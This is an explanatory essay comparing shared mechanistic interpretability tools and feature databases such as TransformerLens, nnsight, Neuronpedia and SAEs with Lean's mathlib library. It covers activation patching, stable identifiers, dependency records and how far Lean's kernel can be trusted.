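# Shared interpretability tools and feature databases compared with mathlib

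## What are these tools, and what would make them a library?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Engineers write the procedure, but training sets the weights, and no engineer decides what any one of them is for. A finished model can therefore translate or write code without anybody knowing how it does so. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces interpretability research back to the 1980s and earlier. The present programme took shape around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined into circuits.

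Interpretability researchers share software for looking inside models, a public database with tens of millions of entries, and diagrams of individual computations. Mathematicians share something that looks similar at first, a library for the proof assistant Lean called mathlib, in which anyone can use a theorem that a stranger proved. How similar the two are depends on what the interpretability tools store and what a newcomer can safely assume about it.

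### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. An activation is the set of numbers the model computes at one place inside it while processing an input. Activations change from prompt to prompt, unlike the model's weights.

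Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single position. Both parts read from a running total, the residual stream, and add their results back to it. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez and colleagues write the update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

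where $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the state once attention has added its share. Because every part only adds, the state at any layer equals the initial numbers for the tokens plus everything the earlier parts contributed. A researcher can therefore take the sum apart and ask what one component put into it.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example. A model predicts *Rome* after the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" and *Paris* after a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The experimenter first inspects the Eiffel Tower run with the logit lens, which takes the model's last step, the conversion of internal numbers into scores for words, and applies it to an intermediate layer. At layer 20, over the token *Tower*, the top-ranked word is *France* and *Paris* comes third. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again,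 replacing one activation at layer 20 with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run, and the model predicts *Paris*.

A deliberate change like this is called an intervention, and this kind is called activation patching. It supports a stronger conclusion than the logit lens, which shows only that information about France is present at layer 20. Later layers may overwrite that information or never use it. The swap shows that this one activation carried enough information to change the answer on this prompt. It doesn't show whether other routes carry the same information, or whether layer 20 matters for the Louvre or the Kremlin, so researchers normally repeat the swap over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

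They also have to choose what to measure. The usual score for a component $k$ is a difference,

$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{patched run}) - F(\text{unpatched run})$$

where $F$ is some summary of the output, such as the gap between the scores for two candidate words. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the choice of $F$ can reverse the ranking of which components matter. Two careful people can patch the same model and name different parts.

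So far the unit of analysis has been a whole activation, which consists of thousands of numbers. A neuron, a single number inside an MLP, is a smaller unit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations have to overlap.

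Researchers who accept this explanation train a second, small network to pull the overlap apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength on the input $x$. Most of the $\alpha_i$ are zero. Each index $i$ corresponds to one feature. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, uses sparse features to approximate what a layer computes.

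The word "feature" also has a stricter sense. In their survey, Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. They caution that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory. A dictionary item gets its number simply by coming out of training, and it takes experiments to show whether it is a feature in the stricter sense. In what follows, "feature" means only the numbered item.

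A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that someone claims carries out a behaviour. Some circuits describe a behaviour across a whole collection of prompts. The best-known example describes how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Other circuits cover only one prompt, such as an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on that prompt.

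### The tools, from 2022 to 2026

- 2022: Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom's TransformerLens gives researchers access to the activations of models such as GPT-2. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), users can store, modify, remove or replace activations while the model runs. They do so at hook points, which are named places where software can get in.
- Summer 2023: Johnny Lin starts Neuronpedia as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. For a while it is also a game in which players write explanations of neurons. As Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recounts, the players submitted more than 10,000, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. He drops the game in early 2024 to serve researchers.
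- 2024: Two more libraries appear. nnsight lets researchers read and change a model's internals, and a companion service runs large models for them on shared remote machines. SAELens supplies sparse autoencoders.
- March 2025: Neuronpedia becomes open source. Its public data then cover 11 models, with over 60 million features and over 50 million explanations.
- May 2025: Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a library that generates attribution graphs for openly available models. Neuronpedia hosts the interface. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the difficulty it addresses: the existing tools for finding and verifying circuits were complex and sat in several separate libraries.
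- April 2026: Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announces a redesign that wraps a model's original code where earlier versions reimplemented it. It supports 48 architectures.
- May 2026: Neuronpedia adds natural language autoencoders, which translate activations directly into English. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, caution that these can produce incorrect explanations.
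- July and August 2026: Two new frameworks try to join the pieces up. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, store circuits in a common format that software can save and reload. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, link operations from several older libraries into one pipeline.

One organisation, Decode, runs both Neuronpedia and SAELens and releases its code and data under an open licence.

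A dispute that began late in 2026 concerns the unit that the database stores. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide an atlas of neurons and report that a short description can capture what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. They also observe that few current tools work with neurons, and that most use learned features, directions in the residual stream, or a separate model that puts activations into words.

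If the advocates of neurons turn out to be right, many of those 60 million features will lose their interest, but naming will get easier. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has that address because of how the model is built, whereas a feature number means nothing without the dictionary it came from.

### Code, dictionaries and claims

It helps to keep apart three kinds of thing that researchers share, since they can go wrong in different ways.

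TransformerLens and nnsight are mostly code that gives access to a model. Code has bugs, but programmers know how to look for them. For instance, the maintainers of TransformerLens 3.0 run tests that compare each wrapped model's outputs with the original's.

Trained dictionaries are data. Neuronpedia, for example, has a page for feature number 26 out of 24,576 in a dictionary that Joseph Bloom trained for layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The page names the hook point, `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre`, and the text collection behind the dictionary. It also gives two labels written by language models, "mentions of blog posts" by GPT-3.5 Turbo and "references to blog posts and related content" by GPT-4o mini. The feature's direction is part of the trained dictionary, but the labels are guesses about what makes the feature respond.

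Each label is therefore a small claim about what a model does, and claims are the third kind. Larger claims, such as that certain components carry out a certain behaviour, appear mostly in papers. A claim usually depends on the other two kinds, because somebody reached it by running code on a model, perhaps using a dictionary. Mathlib is a collection of claims, so the comparison has to focus on them. A field could share its code and dictionaries perfectly and every newcomer could still have to establish the findings again.

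Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) remark in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that AI models have made interpretability projects easy to produce, but the results are unorganised and hard to find. Their remedy is a crowdsourced map of tools, papers and replications, grouped by topic. Such a map shows readers that a result exists, but not whether they can build on it.

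### Three properties of a cumulative library

A library is cumulative if a newcomer can use a stranger's entry as part of something new without first repeating the stranger's work. Mathlib's users do this routinely. Three properties make it possible there, and we can examine the interpretability tools by checking for each of them.

The first is stable identifiers, which are names that keep referring to the same thing when software, versions and authors change. Suppose a paper reports that feature 26 helps GPT-2 small continue a certain kind of sentence, and a second researcher wants to see what happens without it. She needs the exact model, dictionary and hook point, because feature 26 of any other dictionary is an unrelated direction. If one of those names has come to refer to something else, her experiment may still run and return a number, but the result will describe something else. Larson's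 redesign, for example, renamed `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.0.hook_in`. The old name still works through a table of aliases, which version 4.0 may drop. Different libraries also use different names for the same component. Bayat Makou and colleagues address this with a common naming format, in which `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query projection of attention head 3 in layer 5, at the last token. Their system converts a few common aliases but stores other names as it receives them, so some addresses remain specific to one architecture.

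The second property is dependency structure, a machine-readable record of which results depend on which others. This record is useful when a result turns out to be wrong. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network carries out group operations, a topic in algebra. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, and that they were not comparable because their methods differed. Anyone who had built on either account in the meantime, directly or indirectly, would want to know. Citations help only a little, because they point to a whole paper and seldom to the specific plot or assumption that a later result relies on. Lan and colleagues propose a system that traces each claim to the evidence, assumptions and other claims it depends on. If an assumption fails, the system would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and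 alert the people following those claims.

The third property is checked correctness, which means every entry must pass a fixed, repeatable test to be in the library. For mathlib, the test is Lean's kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of logic. Because mathematicians trust the kernel, they can use a theorem without knowing anything about its author.

Lan and colleagues look for precedents in biology, medicine and software engineering: a reporting standard for microarray experiments, a scheme for grading clinical evidence, and a set of rules for writing reliable C++. They want interpretability guidelines to stay open to revision, and they explicitly do not want them to serve as definitive checklists of correctness. That is reasonable for a young field, but it falls short of the third property, because guidelines improve the average entry but a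 stranger would still have to check an entry before relying on it.

Most claims about a model are empirical, so an entry test for them would normally be an experiment. The nearest existing measure is faithfulness, which uses interventions to gauge how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Bayat Makou and colleagues' re-examination of the GPT-2 small circuit shows what a rerun can find. The original study singled out three attention heads that move the right name into the answer and two that work against it, and in the rerun the same heads had the strongest effects in each direction. A further group of heads, which the original study described as steering the three name-moving heads, had the expected effect on only two of them. Replacing the outputs of all three name-moving heads with averages barely changed the model's preference for the right name, from 3.484 to 3.520,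 so this test gave no sign that the heads are necessary for the answer. A single verdict on whether the circuit replicates would hide these differences, so someone planning to build on it would need to know which of its component claims had passed, and under which test.

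## What makes mathlib a library that later work can build on?

Mathematicians depend on more results than any of them could check. According to *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026), they usually rely on papers by people they know or on journals they trust. Mathlib gives them another option, because it contains only formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes far too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software called a proof assistant.

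Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, and in 2017 Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl split parts of its core library into a separate project, mathlib. Hales reports that mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. It covers most of undergraduate mathematics, much of what graduate students learn, and some research topics, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

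### How a theorem gets in

Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes makes a good small example. LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, a page on a search site for the library, reproduces the source code. The name and the statement fit on one line:

`theorem Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p`

In words, for every natural number $n$ there is a prime $p$ at least as large as $n$. Nearly every step of the proof that follows cites a declaration (a named definition or theorem) already in the library.

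| Step of the argument | Declarations it uses |
|---|---|
| Let $p$ be the smallest prime factor of $n! + 1$. | `minFac` |
| This makes sense because $n!$ is positive, so $n! + 1$ isn't 1. | `factorial_pos`, `minFac_prime` |
| Suppose $p$ were $n$ or less. Then $p$ would divide $n!$. | `dvd_factorial` |
| But $p$ also divides $n! + 1$, so it would have to divide 1. | `minFac_dvd`, `Nat.dvd_add_iff_right` |
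| No prime divides 1, so $p$ is larger than $n$. | `not_dvd_one` |

People leave out many details even when they write in Lean, such as which kind of addition a plus sign means. A part of Lean called the elaborator fills in what is missing and produces a proof term, a single expression with every step spelled out. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel therefore verifies a proof term $\pi$ of a statement $\tau$ by checking that $\pi$ has type $\tau$.

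De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the elaborator as untrusted by design. If it builds a bad term, the kernel has to reject that term by itself. The author is untrusted too, whether a professor, a student or a language model. Mathlib's automated tests add a few checks, such as looking for axioms beyond the three that the whole library rests on.

The file with Euclid's theorem also proves that the set of primes has no upper bound. The four-line proof applies Euclid's theorem, `exists_infinite_primes`, to $n + 1$ to get a prime larger than $n$. It doesn't use factorials, and whoever wrote it needed to know what Euclid's theorem states but not how it is proved.

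### Linters and reviewers

Code admitted to mathlib must contain correct proofs and also satisfy linters, which are programs that check it against the project's requirements. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) counts 26 linters in mathlib that inspect each command as the author writes it, another 10 such linters in packages that mathlib depends on, and 17 that check finished declarations.

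Many of these linters only enforce a style guide, but some directly affect reuse. One flags variables that a proof never uses. If the unused variable is a hypothesis, the theorem holds more generally than its author realised, and removing the hypothesis gives later users the stronger version. A prototype linter warns about subtraction of natural numbers when no positivity assumption is in force. In Lean this subtraction stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, which is a common trap for beginners.

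People then review the contribution, as mathlib has required since it began. A bot merges a change only after one of about 30 maintainers approves it. A wider group of reviewers can recommend changes to the maintainers, and about a third of the changes merged in the year before the paper had such a recommendation.

Because the kernel has already checked the proof, reviewers can focus on whether the documentation makes sense, where the result belongs and, above all, whether the design is good. A definition can usually be set up in several ways, and Baanen and colleagues stress that some are much easier to use afterwards than others. Taylor, who mostly has AI write his Lean code, thinks that formalising to mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because it forces the author to look for the most effective way to state it.

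All this is slow. Baanen and colleagues counted about 1,500 open contributions, and most maintainers fit the work around teaching, supervision or administration.

### The dependency graph

A proof term names every declaration that it uses, so Lean records dependencies without anyone having to write them down. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extracts this record from the 2 February 2026 version of mathlib. It reports 308,129 declarations in 7,563 modules (source files) and 8,436,366 edges, each running from a declaration to one that it refers to. The longest chain of references has 84 links.

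Lean inserted 74.2% of the graph's edges automatically, so they are not visible in the source code. For example, `Nat.lt_irrefl` states that no natural number is less than itself, and its author cites only one earlier theorem, that $n + 1 \le n$ is impossible. The graph has three edges for it because Lean also has to look up what the symbol < stands for and what it means for natural numbers.

Li and colleagues also separated the edges by where they come from. 43.9% appear only in proofs, 8.1% appear only in statements, and the rest appear in both. This distinction is useful for repairs. If a lemma used in a proof turns out to be unavailable, someone can look for another proof of the same theorem, whereas changing a definition in the statement changes the theorem itself.

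Mathlib's dependency graph doesn't closely match the way people organise mathematics. Contributors sort declarations into files and namespaces, which are prefixes such as `Nat` at the front of a name. Li and colleagues compared these groupings on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Files and namespaces score 0.71 against each other. When an algorithm grouped declarations purely by how densely they depend on one another, its clusters scored only 0.34 against the human groupings. In addition, 50.9% of dependencies link declarations in different namespaces. Browsing by subject is therefore a poor way to find out what a theorem depends on.

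Files turn out to be a very coarse unit as well. To use a declaration, a file has to import the file that contains it, either directly or through a chain of imports, and an import brings in everything at once. For a file $m_i$ that imports a file $m_j$, Li and colleagues define utilisation as

$$\text{util}(m_i, m_j) = \frac{|\text{refs}(m_i) \cap D_{m_j}|}{|D_{m_j}|}$$

where $D_{m_j}$ is the set of declarations in the imported file and $\text{refs}(m_i)$ is everything that the importing file refers to. In one of their examples a file imports about 50 declarations and uses two of them, or 4%. The median over the whole library is 1.6%.

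Li and colleagues treat the low figure mainly as an engineering problem, because changing one file forces Lean to recompile many others that hardly use it. But the figure is also relevant to how detailed a dependency record should be, since a record that only tracked dependencies between files would connect almost everything to almost everything.

### When names change

Names in mathlib can change. Contributors constantly generalise theorems and reorganise whole areas, so code written for one version may not compile with the next. When contributors rename a declaration, they mark the old name as deprecated. It keeps working for several months, and anyone who uses it gets a warning that gives the new name.

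Mathlib recently renamed the theorem that the set of primes has no upper bound from `Nat.not_bddAbove_setOf_prime` to `Nat.not_bddAbove_setOfPred_prime`. Its current documentation still lists the old name, with a deprecation marker dated 9 July 2026. Euclid's theorem, in the same file, has kept its name.

Renamed files are harder to handle, because Lean reads a file's imports before any warning can appear. The maintainers keep a module under the old name so that existing imports still work, and a linter suggests what to import instead.

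Once the old name is gone, a project that still uses it doesn't compile, and its author can see which line is at fault. There is no such warning when a feature number changes meaning. Inside mathlib, the bot keeps the main version always passing all its tests, so a contributor who renames something has to fix every use of it in the library before the change can go in. Outside projects have to fix their own uses. An exact reference to a mathlib theorem therefore needs a version as well as a name, just as Li and colleagues identify the snapshot behind their figures.

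Maintaining the library can take a lot of work. Lean 4 isn't compatible with Lean 3, so the community had to port mathlib, moving about a million lines in ten months with the help of an automatic translator. Contributors marked hurried workarounds with well over 5,000 notes in the code, and roughly 1,500 of those notes remained in 2025.

Compiling catches broken proofs, but it can miss an edit that changes what a statement means without breaking its proof. For example, Baanen and colleagues describe how someone moving code between files can forget to close a section, so its assumptions carry over into the code that follows. A linter now checks for unclosed sections.

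### Can the kernel be wrong?

The kernel could accept a false theorem if its rules were inconsistent or if the program applied them incorrectly.

Lean's rules come from type theory. Bertrand Russell discovered in 1901 that defining sets without restriction leads to contradiction, as with the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. In type theory, such a definition is a syntax error. For readers more used to set theory, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which translates the standard axioms of set theory into Lean's kind of type theory, and translates a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional large infinities. Trusting Lean's rules is therefore not very different from trusting the foundations that most mathematicians already accept.

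The program has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple repeated calculation. The disproof had no gaps and the kernel accepted it, but it was wrong. The kernel failed to check some of the parameters in certain nested definitions, and a badly formed expression in one of those parameters made it possible to prove `False`, from which anything follows. De Moura and his colleagues posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report. Only code that passes declarations straight to the kernel could trigger the flaw, because Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the bad expression.

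The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that the episode undermines one of the main reasons for storing proof terms, that other software can recheck them. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He favours an older design, in which only a protected part of the program can create theorems and nobody needs to store the proofs.

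De Moura replies that the two bugs were unrelated, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean bug was discovered. A search with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught them all. This only partly answers Paulson's objection, because a second checker helps only people who keep it up to date.

Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which shows that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. The proof is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked it and it has to assume that the set theory is consistent. Still, con-leche can recheck all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads, so a sceptic can repeat the proof check that every theorem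 had to pass to enter the library.

### What the kernel doesn't check

A kernel without a single bug would still have nothing to go on but the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, has an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. It still compiles because it is well-formed. The kernel will reject any attempted proof of it, so this error would soon come to light. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may be easy to prove. Sometimes the formal theorem is a different one altogether. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.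 OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

To know what a formal statement means, one has to read the definitions behind it. Mathlib saves people the most work here because experts have already checked its definitions carefully. Where it has no suitable definitions, readers have to check new ones themselves. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib. The crucial definitions for a recent proof in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI, run to about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

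Theorems provide some protection against bad definitions. According to LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Defs*, `Nat.Prime` picks out the numbers from 2 upwards whose only divisors are 1 and themselves, and a theorem in the same file shows that this agrees with the more general notion of a prime in algebra. If the definition had mistakenly counted 1 as a prime, it would be false that no prime divides 1, and the last step of Euclid's proof would fail. The more a definition is used, the more chances such a mistake has to surface. Mathlib's definition of the real numbers has 26,637 incoming edges in the graph by Li and colleagues, whereas a definition that only two or three theorems mention has had very little testing.

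The kernel also can't check whether a theorem is worth having, so reviewers and maintainers decide what belongs in the library. In the same graph, 44.8% of theorems have no incoming edges, though some of these are presumably goals in their own right, and outside projects may use others. High counts aren't a guide to importance either. The second most cited declaration, with 69,580 incoming edges, is the fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classic result about division with remainders, isn't in the top 100.

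## How does shared code let researchers read and change a model's internals?

Claims about models come from experiments, so researchers who want to build on each other's claims need software that runs the same experiment in the same way. Activation patching, the swap that changed *Rome* to *Paris* in the earlier example, is a standard experiment. Early researchers wrote the code for it themselves, but TransformerLens, nnsight and interp-engine now supply most of it.

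### One patching experiment

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with two similar prompts that differ in one key fact. For example, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", where the answer is Rome, and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of", where the answer is Paris. "Corrupted" means only that the prompt leads to a different answer from the one under study.

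1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one token, with the saved value from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream from the new value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

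The usual measure compares logits, the raw scores that a model gives to words before it converts them into probabilities. Here the logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\textit{Rome}) - \text{logit}(\textit{Paris})$$

and a common way to express the effect of a patch is the fraction of the gap that it closes:

$$r = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

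Some hypothetical numbers:

| Run | *Rome* | *Paris* | LD | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 11 | 5 | |
| Corrupted | 10 | 13 | −3 | |
| Corrupted, with patch A | 14 | 11 | 3 | 6/8 = 75% |
| Corrupted, with patch B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3/8 = 38% |

Patch B shows a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about. The formula gives it 38%, even though it left the score for *Rome* at 10 and only lowered the score for *Paris*, as any patch that damages the model might. It's therefore worth looking at the two scores separately.

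Even so, researchers trust the logit difference more than probabilities. Components add their contributions to the residual stream, so a component that adds 2 in favour of *Rome* raises the logit difference by roughly 2 whatever the other components do. If *Rome* and *Paris* were the only candidates, the same increase could raise the probability of *Rome* from 27% to 73%, or only from 99.3% to 99.9%. Some questions have no single right word. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) adds up the probabilities of a set of continuations that fit an idiom's figurative meaning, does the same for its literal meaning, and measures how far an intervention shifts each total.

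The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Translating the original prompt into Italian would pick out the parts that track the language, and asking for the country instead of the city would pick out those that determine which fact to recall.

The direction of the copy also matters. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can identify different components. If a late component needs correct input from both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the answer, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone makes the answer wrong. If the late component needs only one of them, restoring A restores the answer and corrupting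 A has no effect.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When researchers disable one of the heads that move the right name into the answer, a backup head takes over. This may partly explain why averaging out all three name-moving heads had so little effect in the rerun by Bayat Makou and colleagues. But it's not a complete explanation, because the rerun found no loss at all, and backups usually compensate for only part of the loss (about 70% in another study, cited by Heimersheim and Nanda).

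To build on a claim such as "Layer 6 matters for this answer", a researcher also needs to know the prompts, the token position, the direction of the copy and how the output was measured.

### TransformerLens

In TransformerLens 3, the experiment takes about ten lines of Python:

```python
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
_, clean = bridge.run_with_cache("The Colosseum is in the city of")

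def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = clean["blocks.6.hook_in"][:, -1]
    return activation

logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    "The Louvre is in the city of",
    fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.hook_in", patch)],
)
```

`run_with_cache` runs the clean prompt and keeps the activations. `run_with_hooks` runs the corrupted prompt and calls `patch` at the input of block 6, where `patch` overwrites the activation at the last token (position −1).

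Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and found very little open-source software for examining a model's internals, according to the library's README. Most open models run on code from the company Hugging Face, which names and arranges the parts of each architecture differently. Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens reimplemented every architecture in one common form, called `HookedTransformer`, so researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any supported model.

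The drawback was that somebody had to rewrite each new architecture, and any departure from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug. Support lagged behind the models people wanted to study. On the crowdfunding site Manifund, the maintainer Bryce Meyer said version 2 supported about 200 models. A commenter there counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, so its bugs could affect many other projects.

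Version 3.0 instead wraps the Hugging Face code itself in a layer called `TransformerBridge`. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that records which parts of the original model are the embedding, attention, MLPs and so on. The bridge then attaches the same kinds of hook point to each part. Many models share an architecture, so the 48 architectures supported at release covered about 9,000 models, as Larson reports. `HookedTransformer` still works, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it.

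### Why two correct tools can show different numbers

The old loader also altered a model's weights by default, in ways that made activations easier to analyse without changing the predictions. GPT-2, for example, normalises an activation before each attention or MLP step by subtracting the mean, dividing by the spread and applying a learned scale and shift. Because the mean is subtracted, the activation (3, 5, 7) has the same effect on later layers as (−2, 0, 2). TransformerLens adjusted the weights so that each component's output was already centred. It also merged the learned scale and shift into the weights of the next step, and centred the final logits.

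The bridge doesn't change the weights unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The TransformerLens migration guide describes this as the biggest change in behaviour. If someone moves an old notebook to the bridge and omits that call, the model still predicts the same words, but many of the stored activations differ from those in the old version.

The Colosseum experiment gives the same result either way, apart from rounding, because it copies a whole activation and compares two logits, but other analyses may not. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that measuring a single logit can lead researchers to wrongly credit components that raise every word's score, and that centring helps. Centring was TransformerLens's default when they wrote in 2024, but it no longer is. A sparse autoencoder trained on centred activations may also give poor results on raw ones.

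### nnsight and NDIF

nnsight works on the original model code, whatever its architecture. The same experiment looks like this:

```python
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    clean = model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace("The Louvre is in the city of"):
    model.transformer.h[5].output[:, -1] = clean
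    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

The output of block 5 is the input of block 6, so this program and the TransformerLens one change the same activation.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, built the system around what they call an intervention graph. They treat a model as a graph of values $V$ and operations $A$, and an experiment as a small extra graph with its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of edges connect them:

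$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The getters $\mathcal{G}$ carry values out of the model into the experiment, and the setters $\mathcal{S}$ carry results back in. In the example, a getter reads block 5's output on the Colosseum prompt, and a setter writes it to the same place on the Louvre prompt. The combined graph can't contain a loop, so an experiment can't change layer 3 using a value that only exists once layer 3 has run.

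nnsight could save this graph as a text file, separate from both the model and the machine that ran it. A researcher could therefore add `remote=True` and send the experiment to nnsight's companion service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded and ready. Many people can use one copy of a model at once, because each experiment affects only its own run.

The motivation was a gap between the models researchers studied and the best ones available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although much stronger open models had come out by then. They suspect that engineering difficulties are part of the cause, since just loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory.

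In a test of activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, nnsight and three other libraries each took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds, so speed was no reason to prefer one. Loading the model took 6.0 seconds in nnsight and 20.6 in TransformerLens, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights. That comparison predates TransformerLens 3.0 and may no longer hold.

Running an experiment remotely on NDIF added a roughly constant delay but avoided the time needed to load the model. In their tests, this made NDIF faster than a researcher's own dedicated machine for models of 3 billion parameters or more. They also compared it with Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals had to send activations to the researcher's computer and back, whereas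 NDIF could compute the logit difference on the server and return only that.

The latest release of nnsight, version 0.8.4, came out in November 2026, and the mechanism has changed since the paper. According to NDIF's *nnsight* documentation for version 0.6.2, the library now captures the researcher's code and runs it alongside the model, pausing the code whenever it needs a value the model hasn't computed yet. The code must request values in the order the model produces them, or it fails with an error. Experiments are easier to write because they are now ordinary Python. But a Python program may behave differently under another version of the library, whereas the paper's graph was a self-contained record of an experiment.

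NDIF is open and free to use. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it runs on a publicly funded cluster at the University of Illinois, and users need an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States. People elsewhere can run nnsight on their own hardware. NDIF's users can also run experiments through a web app without writing code. NDIF can't host proprietary models such as Claude unless their owners take part, so the most capable systems aren't available on it.

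### interp-engine

Neuronpedia has the different problem of serving many website visitors at once. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents the software that now runs the site's live features, including steering and circuit tracing. The software builds on vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, and adds 34 standard hook points, whereas ordinary vLLM gives access only to the residual stream.

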